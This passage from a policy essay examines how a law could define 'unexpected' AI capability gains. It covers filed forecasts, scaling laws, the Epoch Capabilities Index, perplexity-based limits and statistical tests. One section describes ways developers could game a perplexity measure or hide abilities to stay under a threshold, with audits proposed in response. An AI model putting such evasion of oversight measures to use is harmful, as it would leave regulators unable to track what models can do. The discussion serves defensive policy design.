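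Company leaders were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong, all because the predicted event had not happened in time. Three of those four came from the heads of AI companies: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce. Todd's estimate is a better guide to the size of the error because the site has settled only five predictions and deliberately selects the most prominent ones.

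The direction of the error matters for a reporting rule. If developers' filings resembled the experts' forecasts, results would often exceed them and the regulator would receive many reports. If the filings resembled the leaders' public statements, real surprises could go unreported. But leaders speak partly to investors and customers, so a forecast that a company's engineers write for a regulator might be quite different.

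The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and revises them every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

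Three months later the error had reversed, and progress was faster than predicted. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously thought it only 50% likely to arrive before 2029.

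Under a forecast rule, the 1.7 result would have been unexpected. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a result above its top, and under the model this one had a chance of less than 4%. However, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the lower end of that range the August forecast might have been accurate. A law can't treat a result as exceeding a forecast if the measurement is less precise than the forecast. The new dates for 2027 are also predictions, and nobody can score them yet.

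METR's estimate shows why a dated record would be useful to the companies themselves. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic may be close to its own threshold for automated research. But outsiders cannot tell without knowing what rate of progress the company expected and when it recorded that expectation.

Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes reasonably compelling arguments that by August 2025 AI might complete, with 50% reliability, software tasks that take people eight hours, but AI did not reach that level by then. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling faster in 2025 than in 2024 (about every 135 days, compared with 185), but without the large jump that those arguments had suggested.

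These errors suggest that even careful forecasters need wide ranges when predicting more than a few months ahead, and that forecasts go out of date quickly. Developers should therefore be free to revise their filings, but a revision should apply only to models they have not begun to train. Otherwise a developer could raise its forecast the day after seeing a surprising result. A large upward revision may also be worth reporting, because it shows that the developer has learned something important before it has a model to test.

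### Outside forecasts as a check

A regulator could compare each filing with a forecast from someone who has no stake in the result. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for a single problem would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI systems can now do much of this work more quickly and cheaply. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark.

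Collective forecasts could also serve as the baseline. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million settled questions found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Neither kind of forecast should replace the developer's own. Outsiders don't know how much computing power a company plans to use or what its early experiments have shown. They would have to make conditional forecasts, such as the likely score if the company trains on twice as much data. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that AI forecasters still have to prove. Todd's results suggest that outsiders may also expect too little. If a developer files a predicted range of 60 to 80 and an outside forecast is 30 to 50,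 the developer may be padding its range or may know more. The difference is a good reason for the regulator to ask for an explanation, but not to reject the filing.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers can reasonably object that forecasts reveal their plans. A rival that learned a company expected a large jump in cyber ability within four months would know something about the timing and purpose of that company's next model. Filing forecasts confidentially would mostly solve this problem. Under the Code, the AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks, which the AI Act requires it to keep confidential, while the public sees a summary. But outsiders can't check whether the regulator is scoring confidential forecasts properly. A law could require each forecast to be published some months after the model's release, when rivals would have little use for it. In the meantime, the developer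 could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast, so that anyone could later check that the forecast hadn't been altered.

A more difficult objection is that a company's lawyers might advise it to predict high, since a low forecast leads to reports and perhaps to accusations that the company doesn't understand its own models. But if criminals used a model in a cyberattack, the victims could cite a high forecast as an admission that the company had foreseen the danger and released the model anyway.

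The Code gives companies little protection against having their forecasts used against them. It recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not say the same about forecasts. It also says that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change", which might protect a company from a charge of breaking a promise, but not from a charge of having foreseen a danger. A statute could go further and restrict the use of filed forecasts in court.

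Without such protection, a lawyer who feared both legal risks would recommend a range, such as firm B's 10 to 95, so wide that it neither admitted to a dangerous ability nor left room for a surprise. American courts can often compel companies to hand over internal forecasts anyway, so a filing might add less legal risk than it seems. But companies could also stop writing down honest forecasts, which would leave the regulator and their own safety staff with less information.

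## Scaling laws and capability trends as the baseline

The baseline for expected capabilities could come from a scaling law, which predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it, or from an industry trend, which extrapolates from the scores of past models. Either formula would give the developer and its lawyers less influence over the forecast, but someone still has to choose the formula, and that choice can decide whether a result counts as unexpected.

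### How a scaling law works

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. At each position in the text, a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these values over a text that the model did not see in training.

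The simplest scaling law relates the loss *L* to the training computing *C*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*<sup>*a*</sup>

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because text is not perfectly predictable. *A* and *a* are positive constants. A developer estimates all three by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses, then extends the curve to the size of the planned model.

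Suppose *E* is 1.7, *a* is 0.15, and the second term is 0.4 for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Multiplying the computing by 100 halves the second term, because 100<sup>0.15</sup> is about 2. The predicted loss is therefore 2.1 at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 1.9 at 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.8 at 10<sup>28</sup>. Each hundredfold increase lowers the loss by a smaller but predictable amount. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

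Before training, a developer could file the constants of its scaling curve and the amount of compute it plans to use, and a regulator could check the arithmetic. But a scaling curve holds only for one training recipe. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments of up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. At that scale, better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, a model trained with 2025 methods performs like one trained with 2019 methods and about 44 times the compute, an improvement that a forecast based only on the number of operations would miss.

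These experiments used one ten-millionth of the computing power set as California's threshold, so the exact factors may not hold for frontier models. Still, a developer that finds much better data will probably do better than its old scaling curve predicts, and a regulator would want to know about that.

### Why a smooth loss can hide a jump

Regulators care about what a model can do, which loss does not measure directly. Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 definition of emergence became standard, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the scale at which performance would improve.

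Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an answer counts only if every step is right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | Average errors per answer | Share of answers wholly right |
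|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.92 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

A law could require developers to report any score that rises by more than 20 percentage points from one model to the next. If the law scored whole answers, a developer whose model went from the top row to the bottom one would have to report a gain of 55 points. If it scored single steps, the same model would show a gain of 8 points, and the developer would not have to report it.

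The number of questions matters too. With 75% accuracy per step, a model gets about 3 answers in 1,000 completely right, so it has a 73% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. An ability that has been growing all along then seems to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues found evidence of both effects. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which accepts only an exact match. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

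This does not settle the matter for every ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that on some tasks models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules. An all-or-nothing rule is also often the right one for measuring danger. A laboratory protocol with one serious mistake in 20 steps may be useless, so the rise from 0.12 to 0.67 is a real gain for anyone who wants to use the answer.

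A sensible law would have the developer forecast accuracy per step, which changes smoothly, and then convert that forecast into a range for whole answers. The conversion magnifies small errors. For an answer with 20 steps, a forecast of 97% to 99% per step becomes a range of 54% to 82%. The conversion also becomes unreliable if the model learns to correct its own mistakes, because a single wrong step then no longer ruins the answer. If whole answers scored higher than forecast while accuracy per step matched its forecast, that would be a sign that the model had learned to do this.

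### Attempts to predict abilities

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, related training compute to abilities without training any models. They found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores across about 100 public models. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, although some families used compute more efficiently than others. An S-shaped curve then linked the factors to performance on harder tasks. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the results of stronger ones well, including GPT-4's performance as an agent.

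In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took on the harder problem of predicting an ability that no existing model shows. They gave small models extra training on the relevant task, which makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. The more task data they used, the smaller the models in which it appeared. By measuring this shift at several amounts of data and extrapolating back to almost none, they could estimate the scale at which a model without the extra training would acquire the ability. On four standard language benchmarks, the method could predict emergence in models trained with up to four times the computing power of those they had tested. A developer planning a tenfold increase would be outside that range. The method is also harder to use for dangerous abilities, because a developer would have to train models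 on designing weapons to predict whether a later model could do it.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is much less encouraging. It re-examined existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls, and found a predictable, roughly linear pattern in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, performance got worse, moved up and down, or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

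The findings are compatible, because Ruan and colleagues predicted benchmark scores mostly from other benchmark scores, while Lourie and colleagues examined predictions from loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a newer paper by Patel, Reddy, Mosbach and Bahdanau, also moves away from loss. In a summary of the paper, Patel (2026) accepts that loss extrapolates with "remarkable fidelity" but calls it only weakly tied to the abilities that matter. Two models with nearly the same loss can behave very differently on a task. Testing the task directly is expensive and gives sparse data, so Patel and colleagues look for other measurements to use instead.

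The largest change since these methods appeared is the growth of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Du and colleagues had found that models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well, whatever their size, but this no longer holds for finished models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A baseline that started from pretraining loss would not have predicted the difference.

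No formula from 2022 to 2024 is therefore suitable for a statute. The idea that a few common factors explain many scores has held up better than the fitted curves, and the index that supplies those capability scores is also based on it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks. The index treats each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates ability and difficulty together. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

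Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning models, Epoch AI calculates. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.) This gives a very simple baseline:

expected score = last record + 14 × years since that record

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 67 days later, on 9 November. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the expected rise over that period was 2.6 points, to 171.6. Fable 5.2 exceeded the expected score by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress.

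Other reasonable baselines give very different answers:

| Baseline for 9 November 2026 | Expected score | Fable 5.2's excess |
|---|---|---|
| Last record (169) plus 14 points a year | 171.6 | 2.4 |
| Astra's earlier published score (166) plus 14 points a year | 168.6 | 5.4 |
| Epoch's fitted line | 167.9 | 6.1 |
| Top of the 90% range around that line | 173.9 | 0.1 |
| The older trend for non-reasoning models, extended | 146.4 | 27.6 |

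The excess over the fitted line is larger than the excess over the last record because that record, set by Astra, was itself about 3.7 points above the line. A rule based on the last record measures each gain from the previous record, even if that record was also unexpectedly high, so two large jumps in a row can both look modest.

The fourth row is the closest call. Epoch's range accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of models around the line, and it leaves a 5% chance that the next record will be above the range. The newsletter gives Fable 5.2's score only as a whole number, so the unrounded score could be on either side of 173.9, the top of the range. Fable 5.2 was unexpected by this standard only if its score was above that. Epoch also fitted the line to data from 1 September and has since changed its scoring method.

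### Whose progress the trend measures

A trend in the industry's best score shows how fast the frontier is moving but can miss a leap by a single company. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models roughly tied. OpenAI's best score had risen in 75 days by about as much as the industry record had. But because the last record was now 174, the expected score under the rule would have been 174.3, and OpenAI would not have had to report. Which company had to report would have depended on which released first.

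Under a forecast pooled across the industry, companies behind the frontier would escape the threshold even more easily. Google's best model in Epoch's data of 1 September was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 157 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by 23 October. A rise of nine points in ten weeks is more than three times the usual rate, though part of it probably reflects the difference between a small, fast model and a flagship. Argon set no record, so its gain would not have counted under an industry baseline.

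The remedy is to measure each developer against its own trend line. Anthropic already does this with an internal version of the index. In 2026 it fitted a line to the scores of eight of its earlier models, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead, while the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 above it. Eight models are few for fitting a line, and a new developer would have none, so the industry's rate would have to apply until a developer had its own record.

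An internal index also covers models that a company has not released, which Epoch usually cannot test, but outsiders can't easily verify the scores. Anthropic includes results from private benchmarks and has published its scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by an independent statistical consultant, uses values read off the image. To apply a law that relied on such an index, regulators would need the exact scores and the underlying test results.

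### A legal standard in private hands

Epoch AI owns the public index and can change it whenever it sees an improvement. This is how research should work, but it creates a problem for a statute that relies on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, while the November newsletter gives 169. That three-point difference is more than the index is expected to gain in two months. Claude Fable 5.1 also moved from 164 to 166 between Lee's analysis and the October newsletter.

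In November, Epoch also replaced the statistical method behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart and colleagues say that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. That is small for research purposes, but it is two-fifths of Fable 5.2's excess in the simplest calculation. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a more technical problem. On an S-shaped curve, a perfect score corresponds to infinite ability, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Using 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which the law is about, because they are the ones with perfect scores.

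A drafter could solve most of this by naming a fixed version of the index, as American federal agencies normally must when they adopt a private technical standard. The regulator would store the benchmark results and the code, and score the old record and the new model with the same version. The drawback is that, over time, every new model will pass more and more of the benchmarks in a fixed version.

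Developers could also train for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index would then overestimate their models. It runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of companies publishing only their best results but does not remove the incentive to train for the benchmarks. Under a reporting law, this incentive would partly reverse because a company might prefer a lower score, so the minimum standards for elicitation would have to apply to these benchmarks too.

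Even an honest overall score is an average across fields, so it could hide a sudden gain in one dangerous field. Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall score also doesn't translate directly into useful work. When Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks, neither met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees. Epoch has also compared models on cybersecurity alone, and a separate index for each field named in the law would be a better legal baseline than a single overall score.

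### When the trend speeds up

When the baseline is a trend, the faster AI improves, the larger the gain that counts as expected. If progress doubled from the present 14 points a year to 28 and the regulator updated the trend line, a 14-point rise in six months would be on trend, though it now takes a full year. The duty to report would therefore weaken when governments most needed warning.

Never updating the trend line has the opposite fault of requiring too many reports. A regulator that had kept the trend for non-reasoning models would have expected a score of about 146 in November 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025, and every record since then would have required a report, whether or not the regulator learned anything new from it.

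Analysts also disagree about when a trend changed, even when they use the same index. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024 and estimated that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The later one dated the change to the reasoning models of September 2024 and estimated a rise from 6 points a year to 14. In a statute, such differences would let a company's lawyers choose between baselines.

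The best compromise is probably to fix the trend line for a set period, such as a year, and to treat any change in its slope as a separate event. The regulator can detect a change in the public trend without company reports, but it would depend on developers for information about their internal models. A developer should therefore have to report when its own trend line steepens, even if no single model is far above that line.

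METR's time horizons have the same problem in a different unit. To calculate one, METR first measures how long human professionals take to complete a set of tasks. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Because the horizon has tended to double at regular intervals, the forecast is multiplicative:

expected horizon = last horizon × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

Here *t* is the time elapsed and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose the last measured horizon was 10 hours and nine months have passed. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate in March 2025, the expected horizon is 24 hours. With the 135 days that Greenblatt gives for 2025, it is 41 hours. A result of 35 hours would therefore be well above the first forecast but below the second.

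A measure in hours is easier for a legislator to understand than one in index points, but it stops working when models complete the longest available tasks, as happened with UK AISI's cyber tests. Timing skilled people on tasks that last weeks is also slow and expensive. And a 50% success rate may be far too low for a hospital but could be enough for a criminal who can try again.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

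On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Part of the proposal's appeal is that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, does not become less useful over time in the way benchmarks do.

Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the model's loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the loss rather than the perplexity and measures it on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

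Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits to AI development, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. Perplexity could also serve as a baseline for reporting. A developer would file the loss its scaling law predicts for a model on a shared text, and would report if the finished model's loss was much lower.

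Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A loss baseline would have picked up this recent acceleration but missed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in the years before it, including its first reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

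Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds, Kaplan argues, and capping it would give companies an incentive to get more out of that stage.

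The evidence for the first objection is strong. A summary of Anthropic's figures by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores lower than both o1 and o3. Epoch's public index ranks the models in the same order, with o3 at 147, o1 at 143, GPT-4.5 at 138 and GPT-4o at 129, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

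Gaming is also a serious problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing that letter would be infinite. An auditor would notice this, but a milder version could still work. If a model gives a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up 1% of the text, its average loss rises by about 0.2, because the negative natural logarithm of one in a billion is 20.7. This is more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's scale, assuming that scale also uses natural logarithms.

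Some changes would distort the figure even if the company did not intend to cheat. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can produce shorter or longer tokens. If two models predict a text of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 225, the one that divides it into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token and the one that divides it into 200 has a loss of 1.13. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference. But if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, it may be impossible to tell whether the company has gamed the measure or found a better method. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities that the company had hidden.

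Lower perplexity does not always mean more accurate predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have higher perplexity if its confidence is misplaced. Suppose model A ranks the right token first 80% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.6, and otherwise gives the right token 0.3. Model B ranks the right token first 90% of the time, with a probability of 0.7, but otherwise gives it only 0.01. B is right more often, but its perplexity is 2.2, compared with 1.9 for A.

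These objections are weaker against a reporting rule than against a limit. Lorica notes that under a limit on pretraining, companies could shift effort to reinforcement learning or use the waiting time to find better training methods. A duty to report would not restrict training, so it would give companies much less reason to do either. Larsen and colleagues favour even the limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and expect that such a party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text.

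Loss alone does not show which abilities a model has. Pachocki lists the gap between perplexity and practical evaluations among the proposal's difficulties, along with the unknown minimum loss, the *E* of the scaling law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who learned that a model had reached a loss of 0.80 instead of the expected 0.84 would know that something had changed, but not whether the model could now write exploits.

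An unexpectedly low loss would therefore be a good reason to require more testing, though a poor one for a public incident report. A developer can measure the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins. If it were well below the filed curve, the law could require the developer to run its full dangerous-capability tests then and after each major round of reinforcement learning, and to compare the results with a capability baseline.

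## How large a gain must be to count

The margin above the baseline should be wide enough to exclude most chance results but narrow enough to catch real gains. A government can use statistics to predict how many false alarms and missed gains each margin would produce, but not to decide how many of each to accept. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, addresses the similar question of when a modified model counts as a new one. It proposes ways to measure the change but leaves the threshold to lawmakers, because that choice depends on policy and law.

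### Sampling error

Suppose a model solved 60 of 200 hacking tasks (30%) before release, and a later version solved 76 of 200 (38%). A different set of 200 similar tasks would have given different scores, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.2 percentage points for the first score and 3.4 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.4²), or 4.7 points. Dividing the gain by this standard error gives *z* = 8/4.7, or about 1.7.

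The rise from 30% to 38% is significant at the 5% level under a one-sided test but not under a two-sided test. A one-sided test checks only for a rise and requires *z* to exceed 1.645. A two-sided test checks for a change in either direction, so it splits the 5% between rises and falls and requires *z* to exceed 1.96. If a statute referred only to "a statistically significant increase at the 5% level", the regulator and the developer could defend different answers. A one-sided test suits a rule about gains, but the statute has to specify it.

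The baseline also has sampling error, which a drafter might overlook. If the law treated the original 30% as exact, *z* would be 8/3.2, or 2.5, and the result would pass both tests. But the one-sided test would raise a false alarm about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A filed forecast avoids this problem because the top of its range is a fixed number, so only the later result has sampling error.

### Pairing tasks and repeating runs

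The same two scores can be much stronger evidence if both versions attempted the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results question by question. Suppose the later version solves 24 tasks that the earlier one failed, and fails 8 that it solved. The net gain is still 16 tasks, but *z* is now (24 − 8)/√(24 + 8), or 2.8, which passes both tests. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. For this comparison, a developer would have to file its result on every task as well as the total.

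Related tasks have the opposite effect because they increase the standard error. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. If the 200 hacking tasks covered 10 flaws in each of 20 programs, and the standard error also tripled, *z* would fall from 2.8 to 0.9.

Models also give different answers when they repeat a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Turning the models' randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation. A developer could therefore raise its baseline by filing its best run, and an outside tester could create a false gain the same way.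 The law should require comparisons of averages over a fixed number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, a tester needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

An average can hide a change in reliability. In one study, an agent solved 34% of the problems on an average run. It solved 53% at least once in five attempts, but only 16% all five times. A criminal who can easily retry cares most about whether the agent succeeds at least once, while one who gets a single chance cares about reliability. The law can use any of these measures as long as it uses the same one for the baseline and the later result.

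Repeated runs cannot fully make up for having too few tasks. In one of Miller's examples, averaging over *K* runs multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Four runs halve the variance, but a third of it would remain even with unlimited runs, because that part comes from the choice of tasks.

Whether this remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the law is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance from the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A reporting law should normally use the second, because attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in a developer's filing.

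Good testing practice can also leave few tasks for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns evaluators not to adjust prompts on the tasks used for the reported result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for adjustment and 20–30% for the final evaluation, which would leave 40 to 60 tasks from a 200-task test. With 50 tasks and no pairing, the standard error of the difference doubles to 9.4 points, and the 8-point gain gives a *z* of 0.8. A legal minimum number of tasks should therefore count only those in the final evaluation.

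### False alarms across many tests

A developer might compare a model with its baseline on 50 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and the model has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. Lowering the chance for each test to 0.1% reduces this to 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%.

Real tests overlap in the skills they measure, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the chance of at least one is below 92%. The average number of false alarms is still 2.5 per round of testing. Repeating the tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer ran all 50 tests every month at the 0.1% level, and the results were independent, it would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The law should therefore set an error rate for a whole year of testing rather than for each test.

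*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on a popular knowledge test. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, it found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models, which would help a regulator compare a new release with several predecessors at once.

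### The cost of a strict test

Stricter tests miss more real gains. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which compares AI models on shared tasks, gives the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. That difference is 2.80 standard errors without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the strictest level needed to correct for 78 comparisons, it is 4.26 standard errors, about 50% larger.

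A test's power is the chance that it detects a real gain. The table shows the power of several designs when a model's true success rate has risen from 30% to 38%. The figures for the paired designs assume the same overlap between the two versions' results as in the example of 24 tasks gained and 8 lost.

| Design | One-sided test at 5% | One-sided test at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, unpaired | 52% | 8% |
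| 200 tasks, paired | 89% | 39% |
| 1,000 tasks, unpaired | 98% | 75% |
| 1,000 tasks, paired | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 200 unpaired tasks, the rule that nearly eliminates false alarms would miss this gain 92% of the time, which is too often for a law meant to give early warning. But drug regulators received thousands of uninformative reports, which is a reason not to make every 5% result reportable either.

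Testing in two stages largely avoids the choice. If a result passed a one-sided test at 5%, the developer would have to retest both versions on new tasks, and would have to report the gain only if the second result passed at 2%. An unchanged model would pass both stages 0.1% of the time (0.05 × 0.02), the same as under the strict rule. If the first stage used 200 paired tasks and the second used 1,000, the rule would detect the 8-point gain about 89% of the time, compared with 39% for a single strict test on 200 paired tasks. The larger test would be expensive, but if nothing had changed, a developer with 50 tests would need it for only two or three per round. The law would have to set a short deadline for the second stage so that developers could not use it to delay a report.

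### Which unit to use

Statistical significance shows that a gain is probably real, but not that it is large. With 10,000 paired tasks, a gain of a single point could easily be significant. The law therefore also needs a minimum size. If *G* is the measured gain, *SE* its standard error and *d* the minimum size, a developer would have to report when:

*G* − 1.645 × *SE* > *d*

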